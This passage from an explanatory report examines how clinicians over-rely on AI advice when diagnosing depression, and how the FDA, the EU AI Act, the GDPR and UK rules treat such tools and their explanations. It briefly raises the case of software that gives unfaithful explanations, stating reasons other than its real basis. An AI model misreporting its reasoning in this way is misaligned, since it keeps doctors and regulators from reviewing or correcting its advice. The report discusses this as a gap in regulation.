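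Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but the last column shows that radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with detailed reasoning as with almost none. That doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning lets physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Part of the benefit probably came from GPT-4 giving the right diagnosis more often when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the team adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

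The ranked list had the worst result, although it looks most like good clinical practice. A list of alternatives is supposed to stop a doctor from settling on one diagnosis too soon. Radiologists gave the model's top diagnosis in 80% of the cases where both that diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Some may have made the same mistake without the model, and GPT-4 was wrong on only a handful of cases in each format. Still, an explanation that mentions bipolar disorder and thyroid disease won't necessarily make a clinician consider them seriously.

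Other results are neutral or favorable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction brought it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found a clearer benefit in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Marking the relevant area of a chest X-ray improved the accuracy of internists and emergency physicians by 5.7%. The improvement for radiologists was smaller and not significant. Explanations also raised accuracy in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. These results show that explanations can help clinicians accept good advice, which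 is useful because clinicians in the antidepressant experiment ignored so much of it. But all the advice in both studies was correct, so neither can show whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice.

### Does expertise protect clinicians?

Experienced clinicians often resist bad advice better than other people do. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a *Nature Medicine* experiment in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its advice in fluent prose. Among lay people, the explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians were about as accurate as usual even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

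*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports a similar pattern across fields. The four studies it found with no automation bias all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three others with suitable experts and tasks found only weak evidence of it. Many of the studies with stronger effects used online crowd workers, who had little reason to care about the outcome, such as whether a stranger would commit another crime. Those tasks also tended to involve predicting the future, which is harder, so the participants' lack of expertise may not fully explain the stronger effects.

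Even experienced clinicians can miss a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Real mammogram-reading tools are wrong far less often, but these radiologists knew the task well.

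In pathology, the effect looks smaller. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) analyses 560 assessments in which experts estimated the share of tumor cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 assessments, or about 7%, while correct advice led them to fix a mistake in 29. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate of abandoning a correct judgment when the advice was wrong is higher than 7%. Time pressure didn't make experts more likely to abandon a correct judgment, but it made the resulting errors larger.

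*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of a tool that was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists adopted its error to the patient's detriment in 12, which is a tenth of its errors but only 0.2% of all readings. A depression detector makes many more errors, so accepting the same share of them would affect more patients. If clinicians accepted one in ten of the 138 false flags in the clinic of 1,000 patients, about 14 people would receive a wrong diagnosis. At the 30% rate among the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning, about 41 would.

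### Errors that come with no explanation

Clinicians can also rely too much on a tool when it flags nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors.

In the example clinic, the equivalent errors occur with the 12 depressed patients who score below 10. Most explanations accompany a flag, and these patients are not flagged, so the clinician would have no explanation to question. A negative result would also need an explanation, listing the symptoms that never came up in the conversation.

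### Why checking the advice can be as hard as the diagnosis

AI has done best where clinicians can check its output quickly. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut the reading workload by 44%. The radiologist could look at the area the AI had marked and decide whether it was suspicious.

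A diagnosis written in prose is harder to check. In another trial covered by *AI Consilium*, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with ordinary reference sources, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have used it badly or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial didn't test either possibility. In a later trial on patient management, also covered in the review, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

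Sánchez suggests that verifying a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one, so a clinician can't easily tell when the model's diagnosis is better than their own. When a depression detector quotes a patient's remark about sleep, the clinician can quickly check the remark with the patient, but checking the diagnosis takes longer.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The best-supported remedy is to have clinicians record their own view before seeing the AI's answer. In the skin study, both physicians and lay people were more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its answer first. Physicians' deference was especially strong when they saw a language model's explanation first. Ziadeh and Knoche also cite studies in which people who formed a hypothesis before seeing AI advice used that advice more appropriately and made better decisions.

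Clinicians who make a judgment before seeing the tool's advice can still be swayed by it. The family doctors in the study by Ryan and colleagues gave their own judgment first, yet two-thirds of those who had decided against treatment switched when the tool recommended it. The pathologists also made their own estimates before seeing any advice. A first judgment may protect clinicians more if they also give their reasons, because they can then compare those reasons with the tool's.

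Whether clinicians consult the AI before or after making their own diagnosis may not always matter much to the final result. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnoses over conventional resources both as a first opinion and as a second. The added time is modest, roughly a minute per case in *From Tool to Teammate*.

In depression screening, the clinician can't finish the assessment before seeing the model's flag, because the flag is meant to prompt that assessment. A clinic could first show only a prompt to assess mood, then reveal the probability and the reasons after the clinician has recorded the symptoms, their duration and the other causes considered. This would delay the information most likely to bias the diagnosis. It would also add clicks to a short appointment, and clinicians in a hurry might record a token judgment just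 to see the answer.

The remedy also depends on clinicians staying able to judge cases without AI. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their centers introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

### Showing evidence for and against

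A detector could show the evidence both for and against its result. For a patient flagged because of fatigue and poor sleep, it might also show that she still enjoys seeing friends and has just started night shifts. The heuristic-based explanations in the antidepressant experiment came close to this by including reasons to avoid drugs as well as reasons to choose them. When the advice was incorrect, clinicians who saw these explanations scored 0.327, compared with 0.262 for those who saw feature-based ones. The higher score is encouraging, but the difference was not significant.

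Results from other fields are mixed. In some of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche review, people who saw evidence against a recommendation felt better informed and spent longer considering it. In others, the evidence only added to their mental workload. The poor result for ranked diagnoses among radiologists also calls for caution, because each alternative came with a reason that the model had already given less weight.

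Longer explanations take more time to read and can overload clinicians. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* concludes that some clinicians need a substantial amount of time to understand a model well enough to trust it. Ziadeh and Knoche write that overloaded users tend to either accept whatever the system recommends or stop using it. A short fact that counts against the model's prediction, and that the clinician can check with one question, is therefore likely to be more useful than a long explanation of both sides.

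### Showing uncertainty, or giving no answer

Showing a model's uncertainty should help clinicians decide which results to question. Leroy and colleagues plan to add uncertainty cues to their autism tool and cite earlier work in which such cues helped people judge when to trust AI. But clinicians may not respond as intended. In the melanoma study described earlier, clinicians trusted the system almost equally whether its confidence was high or low.

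Clinicians may also find the controls confusing. The autism tool has a slider that sets the confidence level at which the model underlines a sentence, and some participants asked for a simpler version or a better explanation. A plain statement such as "in patients with this score, about half have major depression" would be easier to use, provided someone had checked it in similar patients.

More drastically, the tool could give no answer in doubtful cases. Orson Xu, who led the skin study, told Columbia that a good health AI should sometimes warn people not to rely on its answer, but the account of the study doesn't describe a test of such warnings.

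The PHQ-9 figures from the first section illustrate the possible drawbacks of abstaining. Suppose a tool flags only scores of 15 or more, clears scores below 8 and gives no answer in between. Among the 1,000 patients, it would flag 79, 53% of them correctly. It would clear 687, only six of whom would be depressed. It would give no answer for the other 234, 32 of whom would have major depression. If the clinic assessed everyone the tool didn't clear, it would assess 313 people instead of the 206 flagged at the usual cut-off of 10. At ten minutes each, the extra assessments would take nearly 18 hours and could find six more depressed patients.

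Letting the model abstain is safe only if the clinic makes time for those assessments. Staff who are used to acting on flags might treat "no answer" as "no depression", much as the breast-screening readers seem to have taken the absence of AI marks to mean no cancer.

### Training and warnings

The evidence that training helps clinicians catch a model's errors is weak. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model. Half of them received advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The course didn't prevent this harm, and the trial can't show whether it reduced it, because all the physicians had taken the course.

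*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which participants classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Brief warnings about AI error, which take little effort to provide, made participants less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The diseases and samples were fictitious, so participants had no medical knowledge to draw on. Clinicians who see the same warning every day might also stop noticing it.

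Both remedies could also make clinicians too skeptical. In the study by Jacobs and colleagues, the clinicians most familiar with machine learning rarely took wrong advice, but they also rarely took right advice, and their prescriptions were no better as a result. Training would be more useful if clinicians practiced on cases with known answers and then saw both the errors they had followed and the correct advice they had rejected. For depression, those answers would have to come from careful diagnostic interviews, which take far more time than testing clinicians on how AI works.

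## What do regulators require?

Regulators decide how much evidence a depression detector needs before it can be sold and what information it must give users. In the United States, decision-support software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it lets doctors check the basis for its recommendations. The European Union offers no such exemption, and its AI Act adds requirements for transparency and human oversight.

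### The four American criteria

Congress created the American exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated January 29 that replaced a version only three weeks old. The guidance isn't binding, but the law is. Software falls outside device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

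1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them, without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

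A "pattern" in the first criterion means repeated measurements. The readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, while a single blood glucose result is medical information. In one of its examples, the FDA allows a tool that uses a lung patient's average daily step count. A depression tool that used a similar average might also be allowed, but one that looked for daily rhythms in minute-by-minute movement, like the activity models described earlier, probably would not.

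The second criterion requires well-understood and accepted sources to support the information's relevance to care. Answers about sleep and mood easily meet this requirement, but it would be harder to meet for a detector that relied on swear words in Reddit posts.

The third criterion allows a list of possible diagnoses or next steps but not a specific diagnosis. However, the FDA has promised not to enforce device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An official confirmed that this can cover a single risk score at a public meeting in March 2026, transcribed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). A program that reads a doctor's notes and displays "probability of depression: 82%" might therefore reach clinics without FDA review, if the doctor could check the basis for the score.

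### What the doctor must be able to review

The FDA makes detailed recommendations for meeting the fourth criterion. The table applies them to a simple PHQ-9 tool and to the case of Maria, the exhausted teacher whose doctor had not yet tested her thyroid. The accuracy figures come from Negeri and colleagues.

| What the FDA recommends showing | What the tool might show for Maria |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended user and patients | For family doctors screening adults, not for emergencies |
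| Inputs, and how to obtain them | Nine answers about the past two weeks, all required, with the date |
| Method, in plain language | Adds the answers; a total of 10 or more calls for a fuller assessment |
| Data and validation results | Sensitivity and specificity of 85% in 47 studies, with a list of groups that the studies covered poorly |
| How the method applies to this patient | Total of 12, with 3 points each for fatigue and sleep but only 1 each for low mood and loss of interest |
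| What is missing or unknown | No thyroid test; past mania, alcohol and recent losses not recorded |

These recommendations cover much of what clinicians asked for in the interview studies. They apply however complex the software is, even if the company treats its method as a trade secret. The agency also wants the most useful information to come first, with more detail available on request, so that doctors aren't overwhelmed.

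The FDA official said that a language model can meet the fourth criterion too, if it gives the professional enough to review. But the guidance recommends no test of whether the stated reasons produced the output. If a model based its output on a referral letter but gave insomnia as the reason, the doctor would be reviewing the wrong basis. Such software arguably fails the criterion, since its real basis is hidden, but the FDA wouldn't normally find out, because it doesn't review exempt software before it goes on sale.

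Developers mostly judge for themselves whether they qualify, although they can ask the FDA for an opinion. According to the guidance, some may need usability testing to show that professionals can review the basis. When asked what kind of testing, the official said the FDA had no specific recommendations.

### A depression tool that fails

One of the FDA's examples, number 32, comes from depression care. The software ranks authorized treatments for a patient by comparing the diagnosis and demographic details in the medical record with outcomes in a database of clinical studies. It names its users and patients, discloses which information it takes from the record, and leaves doctors enough time to think. The FDA still considers it a device, for two reasons:

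- It does not give the doctor the full reports of the studies it relies on.
- It does not identify the studies that best match the patient, or other considerations such as warnings on the treatments' labels.

A nearly identical tool for cancer drugs passes. It ranks chemotherapy drugs in the same way, but it also provides the full study reports, briefly summarizes each study's strength, points out the closest matches and shows the warnings. The depression tool could presumably pass without changing its recommendations if its maker added these features.

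Example 32 therefore tests disclosure rather than accuracy. A doctor with 19 minutes for an appointment is unlikely to read full study reports, and a ranking could be poor even if the doctor could open every report with one click.

Example 31 shows that general facts about a model aren't enough either. The program in this example suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its maker reports training it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails because the doctor can't see exactly which inputs it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A depression detector would fail in the same way if its maker advertised the large training set but the program didn't explain individual flags.

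### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The guidance defines automation bias to include both following wrong advice and failing to act without a prompt. The FDA expects the bias to grow in urgent situations, when users have too little time to consider other information. It therefore doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, however good the explanation.

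The FDA contrasts two versions of a heart-disease tool. One predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events and can fall under the lenient policy on single outputs. The other predicts an event within the next 24 hours and is a device that the agency intends to oversee. The FDA official added that a 24-hour prediction doesn't always fail the fourth criterion and that use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device.

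The rule is unclear for some suicide risk tools. The guidance treats alarms for life-threatening conditions such as stroke as devices, so an alarm for immediate suicide risk would almost certainly be one too. The model in the trial by Walsh and colleagues estimated risk over 30 days, but it prompted clinicians to ask about suicide during that day's visit. Its maker could argue either way about whether the decision was urgent.

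### Three depression tools under the criteria

The FDA has publicly answered a question about only one kind of depression detector. At the March meeting, the moderator asked about software that analyzes a short voice recording and, based on a published, peer-reviewed study, makes recommendations to clinicians about mental health conditions. The official said it would probably fail the first two criteria. An asterisk in the table marks an inference from the guidance.

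| Criterion | PHQ-9 tool for doctors | Voice detector for doctors | Chatbot that tells users whether they have depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Meets it* | Probably fails | Meets it if the chatbot reads only text* |
| 2. Medical information | Meets it* | Probably fails | Probably meets it* |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Meets it by listing next steps* | Fails if it gives a diagnosis* | Fails |
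| 4. Basis open to review | Meets it with displays like Maria's* | Hard to meet* | Fails, because no professional is involved* |
| Likely status | Not a device* | Device | Device |

The PHQ-9 tool could lose its exemption if its output changed from "Score of 12; consider a full assessment", which leaves the judgment to the doctor, to "this patient has major depression", which is a specific diagnosis. The lenient policy would probably not help, because a score of 12 has several reasonable interpretations.

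The main obstacle for the voice detector is the type of data it uses, and neither a published validation study nor a better explanation would remove that obstacle. A developer could avoid it by analyzing only a written transcript, but would lose whatever information the voice contains.

Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends heavily on what its maker intends it to do. Software that gives patients medical recommendations is a medical device, but some software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not. A general-purpose chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis is harder to classify, even if millions of people ask it whether they are depressed.

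### Device regulation is not a ban

Software that fails the criteria can still be sold, but its maker must follow the rules for devices. The FDA describes these rules in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its advisers. Devices fall into three classes by risk, and those in the lowest-risk class generally need no review before sale. The agency also chooses not to enforce the rules for some other devices, such as an app that offers people with a psychiatric condition a daily coping skill.

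The rest usually take one of three routes. In the *510(k)* route, the maker shows that a low- or moderate-risk device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. If no similar device exists, the maker can ask the FDA to create a new category through a *De Novo* request. High-risk devices need *premarket approval*, for which the maker must show safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product.

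Under American law, a company may therefore avoid FDA review if its tool gives an explanation that can be checked. Otherwise, the company has to prove to the FDA that the tool works. Clinicians, however, can't substitute an explanation for evidence that the tool works, or the evidence for an explanation.

### What the FDA has authorized

In the November 2025 briefing, the FDA reported that it had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. It had also authorized fewer than 20 digital mental health devices that don't use AI. Some of these are for people with depression, but the diagnostic devices described in the briefing are for autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

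The FDA's list includes a few AI aids for diagnosing mental illness if autism counts, as it does under the briefing's definition. Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, an article on an app company's website, counts six such aids for autism but found no chatbot authorized to diagnose a mental disorder as of October 2026. According to Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026), the full list had grown to 1,614 authorizations by September but still included no generative AI product for a mental health condition.

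The American company Kintsugi tried to take a depression detector through the De Novo route. Its founder, Grace Chang, described the product to the FDA's advisers in *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*. The software analyzed 20 seconds of speech during a call and gave the clinician a signal to explore further. Kintsugi tested it against structured clinical interviews in a double-blind study. The company had four one-hour meetings with the FDA between 2022 and 2025, about topics including the reference standard, the minimum accuracy, clinical usefulness and how people would use the device.

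Chang's slides mention a lower bound of 75% for both sensitivity and specificity, and no result for 35% of patients. Suppose a tool just met those figures among the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, and depression was equally common in patients with and without a result. The tool would give no result for 350 people, 28 of them depressed. Among the other 650, it would correctly flag 39 and wrongly flag about 150, so only about one flag in five would be correct. Chang argued that a tool with this performance would still help, because doctors now screen for depression in fewer than 4% of primary care visits.

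The FDA never ruled on the device. Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work and closed in early 2026 before filing its request, according to Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026). In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang announced that the company would release its core technology for anyone to use. Kintsugi's spending shows how expensive the device route can be for a small company, but its closure is not evidence that the agency found the detector unsafe or inaccurate.

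### Advice on diagnosis without a clinician

In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical therapy chatbot for adults with major depression. At first, a doctor would prescribe it. Later versions would be available without a prescription and would diagnose and treat depression on their own in people who had never seen a clinician about their symptoms. A final version would do the same for several conditions related to sadness.

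The minutes, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), record that members considered diagnosis without a clinician much riskier than prescribed therapy. To diagnose depression, they said, a system has to rule out medical and other psychiatric conditions, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts, and the AI of the time could not do this reliably. They wanted any future product to show:

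- close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses
- validated ways of ruling out other conditions
- extensive evidence from randomized trials
- a way to stop, or to call in a person, when the system is uncertain or the risk is high

The first requirement is hard to apply because clinicians disagree among themselves about depression. The second depends on facts that a conversation cannot establish, such as Maria's thyroid function.

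The agency's earlier account, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), is milder. It reports that the committee agreed on the potential benefits for diagnosis and treatment, was more concerned about moderate and severe depression than about mild symptoms, and suggested that trials should show the autonomous device performing as well as one with human involvement. Both documents describe advice that the FDA doesn't have to follow.

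According to the FDA's minutes, one member, Tom Maddox, also doubted that reminders could overcome automation bias and suggested that regulators might have to limit what such systems are allowed to do.

The FDA has not turned the advice into rules. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices in general (FDA, 2026). Its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that it is not even draft guidance and changes no policy. Lenz (2026) reports in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper contains 26 questions and that one of its topics is whether to evaluate these devices by their competencies. Comments closed on October 19.

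Some policy may be moving away from the committee's demand that evidence come first. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes the federal government as letting medical AI reach patients before it has been shown to be safe.

### Medical devices under the EU's AI Act

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software intended to provide information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The EU's 2021 classification guidance lists software that diagnoses depression from a symptom score as an example of class IIb.

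An outside organization called a notified body must assess devices in all these classes. The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs such an assessment. Almost any AI detector that a company markets for diagnosing depression would therefore be high-risk, even if a doctor could fully review its reasons.

Three of the Act's articles deal with explanations and oversight:

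| Article | What it requires | Does it cover a detector that is high-risk only as a medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider must make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. Instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. | Yes |
| 14 | The design must let people oversee the system, understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore or reverse its output. | Yes |
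| 86 | A person affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. | No |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a separate explanation for each patient. It requires the instructions for use to describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider might comply with clear instructions and good performance data alone. The article also doesn't set a test for whether an explanation accurately reflects how the system produced its output.

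Article 14 mentions automation bias, but it requires only that the people overseeing the system be able to stay aware of it. The experiments described earlier suggest that awareness often isn't enough to prevent the bias. The right to ignore the system's output is also of limited use to a doctor who can't tell when the output is wrong.

Article 86 applies only to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The list doesn't include ordinary diagnosis, but it does include emergency patient triage, so a psychiatric emergency patient could have a right to an explanation if a system decided how urgently they needed care. Such a right might benefit the patient in the case McCradden and colleagues describe, whom staff turned away partly because of an old diagnosis.

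### When the European duties begin

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

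A depression detector that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device therefore falls under the later date. Its maker should still check the current list of product laws, because how the Act treats medical devices has been under negotiation. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the list where most of the AI Act's requirements would no longer apply directly. In *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, Wery (2026) lists removing double regulation among the aims of the 2026 deal.

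The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the amendment as help for companies that keeps the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says they only give Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could also object to the delay, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Medical-device law applies in the meantime, so makers already need clinical evidence and, for most detectors, an outside assessment.

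### Limits on reading emotions

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, but not from written text.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices interpret the medical exception narrowly. They list a system for detecting burnout or depression at work as an example of what remains illegal. An employer could still offer a text questionnaire without breaking this rule, but would need to comply with privacy and employment law.

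Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but listed as high-risk in Annex III. It's unclear whether every voice-based depression detector counts as emotion recognition. The Act's examples of emotions include sadness but exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, and depression involves all three. If the Commission's workplace example also holds for clinics, a voice detector would be high-risk by two routes. The duties for high-risk systems could then apply from December 2027, and patients could use Article 86 to ask for an explanation. Neither that date nor Article 86 would apply to a detector that used only transcripts.

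### Data protection and automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives patients some rights to an explanation. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization may use health data in such decisions only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must also safeguard the person's rights.

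If a flag only leads to a full assessment by a doctor, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. It probably would apply if a clinic's software rejected applicants for therapy without anyone looking at their cases, a practice the Danish psychologists opposed. But a doctor's signature doesn't always avoid the rule. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision when someone else relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a depression score that doctors almost always followed could count as an automated decision.

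People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that providing a complex formula would not satisfy this right. The company had to explain how it had used the person's data in a way the person could understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

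### The United Kingdom

Britain still regulates medical software under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU law. In February 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on which digital mental health tools count as devices. Whether a tool counts depends on what its maker says it is for and on what the software does. A product whose maker says it diagnoses or treats depression has a medical purpose, while one that promotes general wellbeing usually doesn't.

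Much medical software falls into Britain's lowest risk class, so its makers can declare compliance themselves, without outside assessment. A depression detector might therefore need a notified body's approval in France but not in England. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's Articles 13 and 14. In 2024, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published voluntary joint principles on transparency. These encourage makers to describe a device's performance and limits and, where they can, to explain how it reaches its output.

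NICE advises the NHS on what to use rather than deciding what companies may sell. Its evidence standards for digital health products ask developers to define how much professional oversight a tool needs, show that British professionals find it credible, and back up their performance claims. Its depression guideline, like the American diagnostic manual, tells clinicians not to rely on a symptom count alone. NICE has also assessed digital "front door" tools, which gather information from people seeking NHS talking therapies before a clinician assesses them.

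The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions in Britain's version of the GDPR but kept tighter limits for health data. Whether a decision counts as automated depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved in it. A doctor who only glanced at each of the software's flags before approving it might not count as meaningfully involved.

### Who is liable when the advice is wrong?

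None of these rules fully settles who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. At the FDA's committee meeting, one member, Dr. Clarkson, complained that the division of responsibility among developers, clinicians and patients remained poorly defined. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped create a therapy chatbot, thought developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health company Verily said that in practice the responsibility usually falls on the organizations that use the tools, because technology companies have no equivalent of the malpractice insurance system.

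Courts generally judge clinicians by whether they acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. Suppose Maria's doctor follows a detector's advice, diagnoses depression and never tests her thyroid, which turns out to be underactive. Having followed the detector would be a weak defense, since a competent doctor would probably have ordered the test. It would be weaker still if the explanation had displayed "thyroid function not tested".

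Now suppose the doctor rejects a flag and the patient later attempts suicide. Rejecting the flag isn't negligent in itself, particularly if most of the tool's flags are false. But if the explanation quoted a remark about wanting to die, the doctor would have to show what they did about it. In both cases the explanation creates a record of what the doctor could have known. Doctors can protect themselves by recording what they checked and why they agreed or disagreed, but many appointments are too short for this.

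If the software gave an unfaithful explanation, quoting the patient's remarks when it had based its result on something else, the doctor could say that the maker had withheld the real basis. Proving this might require access to the model.

New EU product-liability rules could help with that problem. Member states must apply them to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. The rules cover software, including AI, and medically recognized damage to psychological health. A court can presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard for the injured person to prove. A separate proposal on liability for AI would have gone further, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

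In the United States, FDA authorization can protect a manufacturer from some lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many state lawsuits over a device's safety. Devices cleared through the 510(k) route generally have less protection. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned the committee that makers of autonomous mental health tools might use authorization to defend themselves against lawsuits from people they had harmed.

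Makers of software exempt from device regulation have no such authorization to rely on, but they can use the terms of the exemption as a defense. To qualify, they must design the software so that clinicians can review the basis for its advice and don't need to depend on the software. If the advice is wrong, the maker can argue that the clinician had everything needed to notice. Courts have reason to be skeptical of that argument, because in experiments on wrong advice, clinicians often followed the errors even when they were shown an explanation.

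## What would a study have to show before an explanation is used in practice?

None of the rules in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom sets a specific test for whether an explanation is faithful. Besides knowing that the explanation is faithful, a clinic needs evidence that doctors recognize depression better with it than with the model's output alone, and that it doesn't make them less accurate when the output is wrong. Recent reviews of depression detectors report no study that shows both.

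### What the existing studies tested

*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* (Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo, 2025) covered 20 studies of depression detection, 18 of which explained their models with SHAP, LIME or both. None of the 20 tested its model in an independent health system, and 40% gave no confidence intervals. The reviewers recorded which explanation method each study used, but not whether anyone had checked the explanations or shown them to clinicians.

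The review found higher F1 scores in studies that combined SHAP and LIME. Trelles and colleagues sensibly attribute this to more careful research, since explaining a model doesn't make it more accurate. By their percentages, only one of the 20 studies combined the two methods, so even the association is weak.

Two reviews look more closely at the labels. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) accepted only a clinician's diagnosis or a PHQ-9 score as labels. That rule alone excluded 253 of the 451 papers considered in full, and the final review covered 15 models from 11 studies. *A Systematic Review of Transformer-Based Models for Depression Detection* (Zhou, Mohd and Zakaria, 2026) covered 46 studies that used transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

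| Models reviewed | Label from a clinician's diagnosis | Tested on outside data | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable models, 20 studies | Not recorded | None in an independent health system | 18 studies gave them |
| Text-based models, 15 models | 8 models | None | Not recorded |
| Transformer models, 46 studies | About 15% at most | 2 of the 11 studies that combined several kinds of data | 9 of the same 11 studies did not analyze how the model reached its output |

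The text-based models all relied on cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of one dataset for testing. This shows how well a model performs on other people from the same source, who answered the same questions in the same setting. Zhou and colleagues list clinicians' mental workload and trust in the model among the topics researchers have barely studied.

Research on related conditions is little better. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, which covers the detection of cognitive decline from speech, found that five studies formally tested their explanations, three had experts review them, and only one measured faithfulness.

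### How accurate are the models?

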